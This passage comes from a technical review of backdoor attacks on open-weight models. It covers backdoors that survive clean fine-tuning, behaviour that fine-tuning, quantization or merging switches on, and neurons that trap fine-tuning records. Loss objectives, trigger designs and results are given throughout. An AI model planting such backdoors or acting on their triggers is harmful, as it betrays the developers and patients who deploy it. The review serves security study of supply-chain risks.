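However, planting the backdoor could make the model much worse at its task. The original 30B model solved 101 of the 300 problems, while the backdoored version solved only 20. A developer who ran the same test on the downloaded model and compared the result with the original's published score would have noticed the drop. The 30B results therefore show that a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning in a larger model, but not that this attack would go unnoticed there.

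Removing parts of the objective made the attack fail in different ways. Without the part that lowers the backdoor loss, the attack success rate was only 5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Without the compatibility part, the released model showed the backdoor behaviour on 99 per cent of inputs that lacked the trigger, and clean training then removed the behaviour completely. This makes sense because the developer's data can correct misbehaviour that occurs on ordinary inputs.

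Cui and colleagues had reached a similar idea by a different method. Before changing any weights, their attack, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the clean gradient. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one comparison, an ordinary trigger scored 0.20 and the optimised one 0.60. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent with the ordinary trigger but stayed at 100 per cent with the optimised one.

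The P-Trojan experiments used three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made each model refuse to answer whenever a film review contained the trigger. Each model then went through two rounds of fine-tuning, first on clean film reviews and then on mathematics and programming. An ordinary backdoor vanished from the 1.5B model in the first round and worked 4 per cent of the time in a 1B model. The P-Trojan backdoor still worked 99 or 100 per cent of the time in all three models after both rounds.

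This headline result depends on the simulated developer mixing clean film reviews into the second round so that the model would not forget how to classify them. Without these reviews, the ASR in the 1.5B model fell to 67 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 81 per cent. Freezing part of the model preserved both its ability to classify reviews and the backdoor. Developers who try to preserve a model's abilities may therefore also preserve a backdoor, at least when the supplier has tied it to those abilities.

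Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7B coding agent, using an earlier split of their data. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 52 per cent for P-Trojan, 40 per cent for the ordinary backdoor and 80 per cent for PersistBD. An attack that combined an optimised trigger with refined weights had a success rate of 100 per cent.

### Why the experiments disagree

*Malice in Agentland* seems to contradict the finding that SFT removes most of an ordinary backdoor. The attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent when backdoored agents were fine-tuned on up to 5,000 clean examples for customer-service tasks, and at 100 per cent when they were fine-tuned on clean browsing data for web tasks, although nobody had designed these backdoors to survive fine-tuning.

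Part of the explanation is probably that the customer-service training changed the model's weights very little. The optimiser AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough upper limit on how far each weight can move. The largest customer-service run took about 310 steps at a rate of 0.000001, which gives a limit of about 0.0003. Zhan and colleagues' SFT took 3,000 steps at 0.00005, which gives a limit of 0.15, nearly 500 times as high. A hospital that fine-tunes lightly to protect the model's general abilities is closer to the customer-service case.

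How far fine-tuning moves the weights cannot fully explain the results. The web experiments used learning rates only 2.5 to 5 times lower than those of Zhan and colleagues, and their clean data came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned. But the attacker had used roughly 11,000 poisoned examples, equal to a quarter of the collection's size, which may have made the backdoor much stronger to begin with.

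If an attacker can only add text to an honest supplier's pretraining data, the backdoor has to survive more stages of training before the model is finished. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean SFT, preference tuning and RL. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download a script from the attacker's server and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

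Here SFT made the backdoor more active. One kind of trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. With this trigger, the 4B model ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries on 30.2 per cent of prompts after pretraining, 92.0 per cent after SFT and 92.7 per cent at the end of training. A pretrained model has not yet learned to respond as an agent. Clean SFT trains it to issue commands, and what it learned from the poisoned documents then affects which commands it issues.

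How the attacker wrote the poison made the largest difference. Hu and colleagues compared example conversations, in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command, with prose that states the rule, for instance in the notes accompanying a software change. By the end of training, the attack's success rate in the 4B model was 3.2 per cent with the conversations and 92.7 per cent with the prose. The researchers suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding but contain nothing that corrects a belief about what a situation requires, though they did not test this explanation separately.

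The type of trigger matters too, although the evidence doesn't separate it from the type of task. In the same 4B model, a rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts. But Hu and colleagues tested the file paths in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is natural. They tested the symbols in unrelated tasks such as searching logs, and excluded requests to install or download anything. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well the malicious command fitted the task.

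*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead of specific text. The backdoored model reveals its system prompt once an input passes a certain number of tokens. The researchers planted this behaviour using programming data and then fine-tuned the model to classify news stories. ASR was still about 40 per cent afterwards, and the model classified news almost exactly as well as one without a backdoor. This is a single experiment, but some news stories in the fine-tuning data were presumably long enough to set off the backdoor, so clean training may have directly contradicted it and still failed to remove it.

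Model size has no consistent effect across these experiments. In Hu and colleagues' work, the final success rate with file paths rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. In Cui and colleagues' work, the ordinary backdoor survived best in the smallest model, while in Zhan and colleagues' work, the backdoor survived best in the middle-sized one. The models differ in design as well as size. A large model's memory may also help an attacker who poisons pretraining more than a supplier who adds a backdoor afterwards. Nobody has run such a test at the size of the largest open-weight models.

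Small experimental details can also change the result greatly. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's and developer's datasets overlapped slightly until the programming tasks were strictly separated. With the overlap, the ordinary backdoor's ASR after SFT was 40 per cent in the 7B model and 49 per cent in the 3B model. After the separation, it was 20 and 8 per cent. With the trigger at the earliest point in the session, the 7B figure fell from 51 to 2 per cent. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model three times, and with file paths the 1.7B model's final rate ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. One measurement of a backdoor's persistence is therefore a poor predictor of another developer's result.

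### What a low success rate is worth

After SFT and RL, the ordinary backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7B model worked in only 2 of 100 sessions when the trigger came early. That sounds like a cure. But if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For *p* = 0.02, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent in 50 attempts and 87 per cent in 100. The attacker needs only one success to steal a set of credentials, and a failed attempt usually looks like ordinary work.

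Real attempts are not independent, and in Hu and colleagues' results this makes a large difference. With file paths, the 4B model ran the malicious command in 50.9 per cent of single tries. Independent tries at that rate would almost never fail 32 times in a row, but all 32 tries failed on 7.3 per cent of prompts. With the rare symbols, the single-try rate was 1.8 per cent. If tries were independent, at least one in 32 would succeed on 44 per cent of prompts, but the measured figure was 10.5 per cent.

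The successes evidently cluster on certain prompts, so repeating one request helps the attacker less than the formula predicts, and varying the request should help more. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, where the model always output its most probable token, repeating an identical session would not have helped.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the deployment. A comment in a popular software library can reach thousands of coding agents, each working in a different context. An attacker posing as a patient could send the hospital a few dozen differently worded messages, but a clinician reads each draft before it goes out. If the trigger is something like conversation length, ordinary use can set it off without any attempt by the attacker. Before any clean fine-tuning, one of the models in *MetaBackdoor* tried to send the conversation history to the attacker in 75 per cent of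 conversations longer than 700 tokens, and in 1 per cent of those shorter than 500.

Even a measured ASR of zero does not rule out a backdoor that occasionally works. In Zhan and colleagues' 3B model, the ordinary backdoor failed in all 100 sessions with an early trigger. A backdoor with a true success rate of 3 per cent would still produce that result in about one in 20 such tests. The researchers could run the test because they knew the trigger. Without knowing the trigger, the hospital cannot tell whether its own fine-tuning left the ASR at 76 per cent, 7 per cent or zero.

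## Can fine-tuning itself switch on hidden behaviour?

A supplier can prepare a model so that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data makes it misbehave. A conventional backdoor already works when the developer downloads the model, and fine-tuning usually weakens it. Here, the misbehaviour appears only after the developer fine-tunes the model. A hospital could test the downloaded model with the very questions that would later reveal the misbehaviour, get normal answers, and then activate it through its own fine-tuning.

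Gloaguen and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can switch on hidden behaviour in language models, using an attack called FAB. The attacker alters the weights of a benign model, publishes the result and does nothing more. The attacker doesn't know the developer's data or training settings.

### Three losses

Suppose the supplier wants the hospital's finished model to mention a certain company. It adjusts the weights θ to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

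$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{noise}}\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+\varepsilon).$$

The KL term keeps the released model behaving normally by penalising differences between its next-token probabilities and those of an honest reference model θ<sub>r</sub>. It is zero when they agree. The loss *L*<sub>adv</sub> measures how improbable the model makes the attacker's preferred answers, which here mention the company. The simulation term applies this loss to ft(θ), a copy of the model that the supplier has fine-tuned briefly on public data. The noise term applies it to a copy whose weights the supplier has shifted by small random amounts ε.

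The simulation term is awkward to lower, because the supplier can change only θ and the loss depends on ft(θ). By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) = J^{\top}\,\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big),$$

where *J* describes how the fine-tuned weights respond to changes in the released ones. For a model with a billion weights, *J* would have a billion rows and a billion columns. Gloaguen and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that a nudge to a released weight moves the same fine-tuned weight equally and no other. The supplier can then copy the model, fine-tune the copy, work out what change would make the copy misbehave more, and make that change to the original. Every update still needs a whole simulated run, and because of this cost the researchers attacked no model with more than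 3 billion parameters.

The attack's success depends on how the losses are weighted. In one test, the behaviour planted in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, was refusing harmless requests. With a weak KL term, the model refused 95.8 per cent of them before any fine-tuning, so nobody would have used it. With a middle setting, it refused 5 per cent at release and 83.4 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics. With the strongest KL term, the figures were 10 and 22.5 per cent, so the attack was both easier to notice and less effective than with the middle setting.

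### Why one rehearsal works for many datasets

Each simulated run used only 50 examples from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset. When the researchers took the developer's role, they trained for 2,000 steps of 32 examples, mostly on quite different material. It isn't obvious that the supplier could learn anything about the long run from the short one.

The approximation for small weight changes suggests why fine-tuning might switch on hidden behaviour. Let *f* be the log-odds that a response names the company, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the developer's fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, *f* changes by about ∇*f*(θ₀)·Δ.

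In the most successful advertising test, the share of responses with the company's name rose from 0.3 to 65.3 per cent, or from −5.8 to 0.6 in log-odds. The supplier therefore needed weights at which *f* was low but the inner product with Δ was about 6.4. It can find such weights without predicting Δ exactly, as long as different fine-tuning runs move the weights partly in the same direction. They plausibly do, since they start from the same weights and all train the model to give a certain kind of answer.

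The noise term covers movements that the simulation misses. If the noise is small and independent for each weight, with variance σ<sub>i</sub>² for weight *i*, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+\varepsilon)\big]\approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+\tfrac12\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_i^2}.$$

The KL term keeps *L*<sub>adv</sub>(θ) high, because a model that never names the company assigns low probability to the attacker's answers. The average can then be low only if the curvature in the sum is negative overall. This means the released model is near the top of a hill in the attacker's loss, and many directions lead down towards the planted behaviour.

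Experiments on the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model support part of this account. With all three terms, 40.1 per cent of responses named the company after fine-tuning on medical data. Without the noise term the figure was 11.9 per cent, and without the simulation term it was 0.2 per cent, however much noise the researchers used. Noise evidently helps the behaviour generalise but can't create it on its own, perhaps because random changes are too unlikely to find weights from which fine-tuning would produce it.

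One result doesn't fit the account well. If the supplier benefits from predicting Δ, rehearsing on the developer's own dataset should work best, but it worked very badly. With Alpaca as the rehearsal data, the rates after medical, programming and mathematical fine-tuning were 40.1, 12.1 and 29.9 per cent. When the supplier rehearsed on the dataset the developer later used, they were 2.1, 0.5 and 1.1 per cent. Gloaguen and colleagues rightly conclude that the attacker needs no knowledge of the developer's data, but they don't explain why such knowledge should make the attack less effective.

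### What happened after fine-tuning

The table gives the ASR in per cent before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on each of four public datasets.

| Planted behaviour and model | Before | AlpacaGPT4 (general) | CodeAlpaca (programming) | OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | PubMedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
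| Answering harmful requests, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| Answering harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Refusing harmless requests, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 | not tested |
| Refusing harmless requests, Phi-2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | not tested |

Advertising is the clearest example of fine-tuning switching on hidden behaviour, because nothing in the four fine-tuning datasets could have taught it and untampered control models almost never advertised. The researchers checked 1,500 answers to general questions for advertisements. A developer who tested only the skill being taught, such as solving mathematics problems, might never see one. The researchers had to prepare Phi-2 a second time because the attack success rate was low after the first round.

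The loss of safeguards is the more dangerous result, but it is harder to attribute to the attack because fine-tuning also weakens refusals in clean models. After fine-tuning on the same data, the attacked model answered 44.5 to 70.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests than a clean Llama-3.2-3B. Before fine-tuning, the attacked model was slightly safer than the clean one, so an accurate safety score would not have revealed the attack.

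Retesting after fine-tuning would expose all of these behaviours, but the researchers also built a version that retesting would miss. In this version, fine-tuning activates a backdoor that still needs a trigger keyword. The fine-tuned 1B model named the company in 40.1 to 68.1 per cent of responses when the prompt contained the keyword, and in at most 0.4 per cent when it did not. Before fine-tuning, the keyword had no effect.

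### How robust is the attack?

The tests by Gloaguen and colleagues support a weaker claim than their description of FAB as remarkably robust to the developer's choices. They varied one setting at a time in the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B and averaged five runs. The table shows most of the results as ASR in per cent.

| Developer's choice | Medicine | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
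| Standard settings, all weights trained | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Adafactor, a different optimiser | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

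The full set of tests covers nine departures from the standard settings on each of three datasets, giving 27 results. Only six exceed 10 per cent, the researchers' own threshold for success. Doubling the learning rate cut the result after medical training from 43.6 to 0.6 per cent. The attack did well only at a learning rate of 0.00005, which is close to the default in a popular training library. The Vanderbilt team used six times that rate, and the Erlangen team used a fifth of it.

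Plain gradient descent probably isn't a defence, even though it looks like one in the table. It moves the weights much less than AdamW does at the same learning rate, so the model may have hardly changed.

The researchers reasonably reply that an attacker doesn't need every attempt to work. Thousands of developers may download one model, many will keep the default settings, and a supplier loses nothing when the behaviour stays dormant in the rest. Even a rate of 3 or 4 per cent is far above the honest models' 0.1 per cent, and might satisfy an advertiser. The behaviour also appeared at a rate of 12 per cent after preference tuning, which the supplier had never simulated. For a particular hospital, though, the outcome depends heavily on details the supplier cannot see. These tests covered only advertising in the smallest Llama model. The attack on safeguards may be more reliable, because honest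 fine-tuning often weakens safeguards too, but nobody has run the same tests on it.

Fine-tuning on AlpacaGPT4 barely activated the advertising in either model. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the training data and the hidden behaviour, since Alpaca consists of ordinary helpful answers and directly teaches the model to answer without advertisements. In their survey, Li and colleagues also note that conflicting tasks sharply reduce the attack success rate (ASR) and that the limits of the attack remain unclear. The cause may instead be that the supplier had rehearsed on Alpaca, because the attack also failed with the other datasets when the supplier rehearsed on the developer's own dataset. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. If conflict is the cause, a hospital that trains on replies to patients, which resemble Alpaca, has some protection.

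The attack also makes models somewhat less capable. In the advertising test, Phi-2 fell from 76.3 to 66.5 per cent on science questions. The 3B Llama model built to lose its safeguards after fine-tuning dropped from 56.7 to 42.7 per cent on programming problems and from 68.5 to 56.4 per cent on school mathematics. Users could notice such a drop in a re-uploaded model by comparing it with the original, but a supplier that publishes its own model avoids that comparison and can even make the compromised model attractive. Gloaguen and colleagues built one that beat the clean model it started from in Galician, by 48 to 42 per cent, and mentioned the advertised company in 92.3 per cent of responses after medical fine-tuning.

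### The idea in image models

Researchers had looked for attacks of this kind in image classifiers since at least 2019. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed the Latent Backdoor in *Regula Sub-rosa*. It hides in a "teacher" model that others adapt into "student" models. Their conference talk, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describes it as a partial attack that the student model completes.

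Write φ(*x*) for the features that the teacher's layers compute from a picture *x*, and *h* for the final layer that the developer trains on top. The supplier arranges that a picture with the trigger δ produces nearly the same features as a picture *x*<sub>t</sub> of some target class:

$$\varphi(x+\delta)\approx\varphi(x_t)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(\varphi(x+\delta))\approx h(\varphi(x_t)).$$

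Any *h* the developer learns will then treat the two pictures alike. To hide the backdoor, the supplier removes the target class from the teacher's outputs, so testing the teacher cannot trigger the misclassification. The backdoor becomes active only if the developer adds the class back by training on data that includes it, and only if φ stays fixed.

Ning, Li and colleagues tried to remove the second requirement in *Hibernated Backdoor* (2022). Clean training strengthens a backdoor when the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions, and their method uses this relationship. It repeatedly trains the model on clean pictures, raises the mutual information between the gradients of clean and triggered pictures, and then trains the model to label triggered pictures correctly so that the backdoor becomes inactive. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another.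 It is only a rough proxy for agreement, because gradients that always pointed in opposite directions would also have high mutual information.

In a test on handwritten digits, the trigger succeeded 0.16 per cent of the time in the released model and 98.22 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 clean images. Ning and colleagues assume that the attacker can collect data similar to the developer's, which was easy in this test because all the images came from the same public collection.

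In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues object that a supplier rarely has such data, and they claim an attack that needs no knowledge of the developer's task. Like FAB, the attack simulates fine-tuning, but it adjusts the trigger and the weights together and tracks how each simulated step depends on the released weights. They prepared CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using only ImageNet as rehearsal data. Developers then fine-tuned it with LoRA on five other datasets. The ASR was at most 0.61 per cent before fine-tuning and at least 99.16 per cent afterwards.

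"No knowledge" is somewhat overstated, because the supplier still has to guess a class that the developer will use. The attack relies on a concept such as "dog" having similar features in different datasets. The fine-tuning also used only 16 pictures per class.

### Which attacks work when every layer moves?

By 2026 researchers had published several attacks, each time judging the earlier ones unrealistic. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Poison-then-Hide* that the earlier attacks often fail when the developer trains all the layers and the new task differs from the original one. Nobody seems to dispute this for the Latent Backdoor, whose attack success rate fell from 99 per cent to zero under those conditions. It is less clear whether the argument holds for the other attacks.

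Their own attack assumes a supplier who can anticipate the developer's kind of task and target class well enough to collect a small, similar dataset, perhaps some public chest X-rays for a model that detects pneumonia. The supplier fine-tunes several trial copies of the model and searches for a faint pattern that makes all of them, but not the original, misclassify pictures as the target class. It then trains the released model on the task and the backdoor together. Finally, it trains the model not to respond to the pattern, by penalising it whenever the target class scores close to the top on a picture containing the pattern.

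Jin and colleagues compared this with their own versions of FAB and the Hibernated Backdoor. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, before and after fine-tuning all layers.

| Model and task | FAB | Hibernated Backdoor | Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers (10 classes) | 99.9 → 52.3 | 11.7 → 53.8 | 7.2 → 54.1 |
| ResNet-50, tissue samples (2 classes) | 63.3 → 97.4 | 83.3 → 97.3 | 57.6 → 97.8 |
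| CLIP, tissue samples (2 classes) | 100 → 59.9 | 54.7 → 53.1 | 12.9 → 73.3 |
| ResNet-50, aerial scenes (45 classes) | 97.3 → 22.4 | 7.0 → 12.3 | 0.0 → 87.1 |
| CLIP, aerial scenes (45 classes) | 100 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.1 | 6.1 → 60.4 |

On aerial scenes, the new attack performs far better than the two earlier ones. On house numbers and on tissue samples with ResNet-50, all three perform about the same after fine-tuning, so the earlier attacks don't always fail when fine-tuning changes every layer. Unfamiliar data can't explain the gap on aerial scenes, because in all of these tests the attacker's images came from the same dataset as the developer's. The number of classes may matter, since Jin and colleagues suggest it as a reason the aerial task is difficult.

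The comparison also puts FAB at a disadvantage. The attack is meant to stay dormant until fine-tuning, but in four of the five cases this version responded to the trigger 97 to 100 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues designed FAB for language models and kept the ASR low at release, so these results probably reflect the difficulty of adapting FAB to images more than FAB itself.

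The ordinary ASR is misleading when there are only two classes. If half the tissue samples belong to the target class, a model that ignores the trigger and classifies perfectly still scores 50 per cent. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, which counts only images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class because of the trigger. On samples from a hospital that neither side had trained on, the flip rates with ResNet-50 were 71.8 per cent for Poison-then-Hide, 63.3 for the Hibernated Backdoor and 58.3 for FAB. Poison-then-Hide, the new attack, again did best, but its lead was much smaller than on aerial scenes.

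The Dormant Backdoor is missing from this comparison, and Li, Wang and colleagues didn't test theirs against the Latent or Hibernated Backdoor either. They report an ASR of 96.5 per cent after full fine-tuning. But the standard result in that series of tests is identical to the result of an experiment in which the attacker prepared the model on half the classes of a collection and the developer used the other half. The figure therefore seems to come from an attacker with closely related data, so it doesn't show that the attack survives full fine-tuning on an unknown task. Until someone tests these attacks side by side, the claim that a supplier needs no knowledge of the task rests mainly on LoRA runs with few pictures.

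Poison-then-Hide failed when the developer's pictures looked too different from the attacker's, even if the attacker had guessed the task and its classes. Jin and colleagues prepared a model with photographs of house numbers and fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, which have the same ten classes. The flip rate fell from 45.2 per cent on house numbers to 0.04 per cent, although the model read 99.4 per cent of the handwritten digits correctly. The amount of clean data mattered less. The attack success rate on house numbers was still 55 per cent when the developer had about 200 times as much data as the attacker.

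### Activation or uncovering?

"Switching on" may describe two processes. Poison-then-Hide first plants a backdoor and then conceals it. In the aerial test with ResNet-50, the trigger worked 99.5 per cent of the time after planting, 0.01 per cent after hiding and 87 per cent after the developer's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the concealment faster than the backdoor. When the researchers set the weight of the hiding penalty to zero in the house-number test, the final attack success rate was 52 per cent, close to the usual 59, so the penalty conceals the backdoor but adds little to the final success rate. The attack is therefore closely related to backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning.

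FAB comes closer to real activation because it shapes the released weights around a behaviour intended for the fine-tuned copy. Even there, the difference may be one of degree. After too few rounds of preparation, the advertising model named the company 11.2 per cent of the time at release and no more often after fine-tuning. Further preparation then hid the behaviour.

Jin and colleagues argue mathematically that the developer's model will behave like the supplier's simulated one if the two training runs stay close enough. They say this doesn't explain how clean training revives the backdoor. In their experiments, models that had learned the ordinary task better while the supplier planted the backdoor tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. The backdoor may survive because it uses features that the developer's training relies on and therefore preserves.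 Learning the task wasn't enough by itself, since models with the Hibernated Backdoor also learned it fairly well but still had an ASR below 20 per cent.

The researchers' tests of seven defences also fit the uncovering account. Two of the defences search a model for a hidden trigger. Neither flagged any of the five released models. One flagged a single fine-tuned model but identified the wrong classes. Pruning a fine-tuned model cut the ASR from 87 to 20 per cent, but it also cut the accuracy from 93 to 62 per cent. More clean training restored the accuracy but raised the ASR to 48 per cent.

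The MIMIC defence retrains the suspect model to imitate a clean one. It brought the attack success rate below 4 per cent every time, but later fine-tuning on clean data raised it to between 7 and 47 per cent. MARTINI, which reconstructs a suspected trigger and trains the model to resist it, left the attack success rate at 81.5 per cent once the developer had recovered the lost accuracy. DeDe, which filters suspicious images at the input, rejected 79 to 89 per cent of the clean ones.

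The exception was CLIP-Inspector, a specialised tool for CLIP. It flagged all five attacked CLIP models, and its repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.2 per cent while accuracy stayed at 95 per cent. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the Dormant Backdoor evaded seven detectors, only one of which, Neural Cleanse, is also in the later study. When a developer trains in several stages, a model could pass inspection after one stage and have a working backdoor again after the next.

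### Compression and merging

Besides fine-tuning a downloaded model, many developers quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Some prune it by deleting weights or whole layers, and some merge it with another fine-tuned version of the same model by averaging their weights. Each of these steps changes the weights a little, and a supplier can prepare for that change.

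Quantization can also trigger FAB's hidden behaviour, although FAB wasn't designed for this. Storing the 1B advertising model with 8 bits per weight had no effect, but at 4 bits the model named the company in 91.8 per cent of responses, almost twice the highest rate after fine-tuning. A hospital that compressed this model to 4 bits would therefore get the advertisements even if it never trained the model on any messages.

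Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, attacked quantization, pruning and merging together. Earlier attacks had each targeted one kind of change and didn't carry over. In their tests, a recent quantization attack worked 96 per cent of the time after quantization and 1 per cent after pruning. The new method lowers

$$L_{\text{normal}}(\theta)+\sum_{T}\lambda_T\,L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta+\delta_T\big),$$

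where δ<sub>T</sub> is a cheap imitation of what the change *T* does to the weights. Random noise scaled to each layer imitates quantization. To imitate pruning, the supplier deletes the smallest weights or drops random layers.

Merging is harder to imitate because it brings in a model that the supplier has never seen. Let θ<sub>b</sub> be the model that both versions started from, Δ<sub>1</sub> the supplier's changes to it and Δ<sub>2</sub> the other model's. With a mixing share α, the merged weights are

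$$\theta_b+\alpha\Delta_1+(1-\alpha)\Delta_2.$$

The supplier can simulate the merge by shrinking its own changes and substituting noise for the unknown Δ<sub>2</sub>. Merging with a safe model can then trigger the attack rather than dilute it, because the supplier has trained the model to misbehave precisely when its changes are at partial strength.

The researchers tried 13 such changes on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, with three planted behaviours, for a total of 156 combinations. The ASR reached at least 20 per cent in 137 of them. As released, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 6 per cent of unsafe requests. This rose to 76 per cent after one common form of 4-bit quantization and 98 per cent after an equal merge with a model the researchers had checked was safe. About half of the 19 combinations that fell below 20 per cent involved pruning methods that remove whole layers. Gentle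 changes also tended not to activate the planted behaviour, as with FAB. In the content-injection test, the ASR was 3 per cent after 8-bit quantization and 2 per cent after deleting a tenth of the weights.

Small choices by the developer could again determine whether the attack worked. One quantization method uses sample text to choose the compressed weights. The ASR was 16 per cent with the researchers' default text, but between 82 and 95 per cent with three other collections. The attack also worked at least 96 per cent of the time after five kinds of compression that the supplier had not rehearsed, but 15 per cent of the time after a sixth. The released models kept between 91 and 101 per cent of the original models' average benchmark performance, so the preparation did less visible damage than FAB often did.

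Memory-saving versions of LoRA usually compress the supplier's weights to 4 bits before training begins, so a developer may combine compression and fine-tuning without thinking of them as separate steps. FAB's low rates with LoRA may therefore understate the risk for these developers, although nobody has tested the combination.

Zhan, Egashira and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their attacked Llama-3.1-8B models, which they had prepared only for compression and merging. When they used programming exercises from CodeAlpaca, the planted advertising never appeared, and the planted backdoor's rate reached 14 per cent before falling to zero. But 100 steps of fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles from WikiText raised the advertising rate to 71 per cent and the backdoor rate to 93 per cent. After 1,500 steps, the rates were still 46 and 88 per cent.

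The difference might arise because CodeAlpaca, unlike WikiText, trains the model to answer requests normally, which conflicts with the planted behaviour. But fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca did activate FAB's advertising in almost half of Phi-2's responses. The researchers leave open which data reliably activate their attack. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from its own messages whether training on them would suppress or activate a behaviour like this.

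## Can the supplier steal the data used for fine-tuning?

Experiments have shown that a supplier can prepare a base model so that fine-tuning stores the developer's records in the weights in readable form, or so that the finished model outputs them when the supplier queries it. Researchers call this a privacy backdoor. How much the supplier can recover depends on whether it can read the finished weights or only query the model.

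### A neuron that stores one record

Feng and Tramèr built what they call a data trap out of a single neuron. It computes *h* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*) from an input *x*, where the weights *w* and the bias *b* are numbers the supplier has set. If a record activates the neuron during fine-tuning, the gradients of the loss are

$$\nabla_w L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\nabla_w L}{\partial L/\partial b} = x.$$

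Dividing the gradient of *w* by the gradient of *b* cancels the slope ∂*L*/∂*h*, which the supplier doesn't know, and leaves the record itself. The supplier never sees the gradients either, but anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compute their ratio. Plain gradient descent changes each number by its gradient times the learning rate, so the changes in *w* and *b* have the same ratio as their gradients.

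For example, a record might consist of two numbers, (0.6, 0.2), and a neuron might have *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −0.3. The neuron's output is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, so it is active. If the slope of the loss with respect to this output is 5, the gradient is (3, 1) for the weights and 5 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weights to (0.7, −1.1) and the bias to −0.8. The supplier subtracts the old values from the new ones and gets −0.3, −0.1 and −0.5. Dividing the first two by the last recovers the record, (0.6, 0.2).

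A second record would spoil this. The record (0.8, 0.4) also activates the original neuron, and if both records had contributed equally, the division would give their average, (0.7, 0.3), which is nobody's record. Fine-tuning can run for thousands of steps and go through the data several times, so the trap has to shut after one use. After it has captured a record *x̂*, its value for any other record *x*, before the cut-off at zero, is

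$$w'\cdot x+b' = (w\cdot x+b) - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,(\hat{x}\cdot x+1).$$

If the last term is large and positive, the neuron stays inactive. In the example, the new value is 0.7*x*₁ − 1.1*x*₂ − 0.8, which is negative for every record whose numbers lie between 0 and 1. Further training then does not change the stored record, just as it did not change the inactive neurons in *Fine-Pruning*.

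The supplier can easily keep *x̂*·*x* + 1 positive by scaling the inputs. Getting a large positive slope is harder. Feng and Tramèr connected the trap so strongly to the model's output that, when it fires, it outweighs everything else and pushes the model towards an arbitrary answer. That answer is usually wrong, so training sharply reduces the neuron's output. With *C* possible answers, this works with probability 1 − 1/*C*, or 90 per cent for ten classes. If the arbitrary answer is right, training increases the neuron's output instead, and the trap then fires repeatedly, which makes its contents unreadable.

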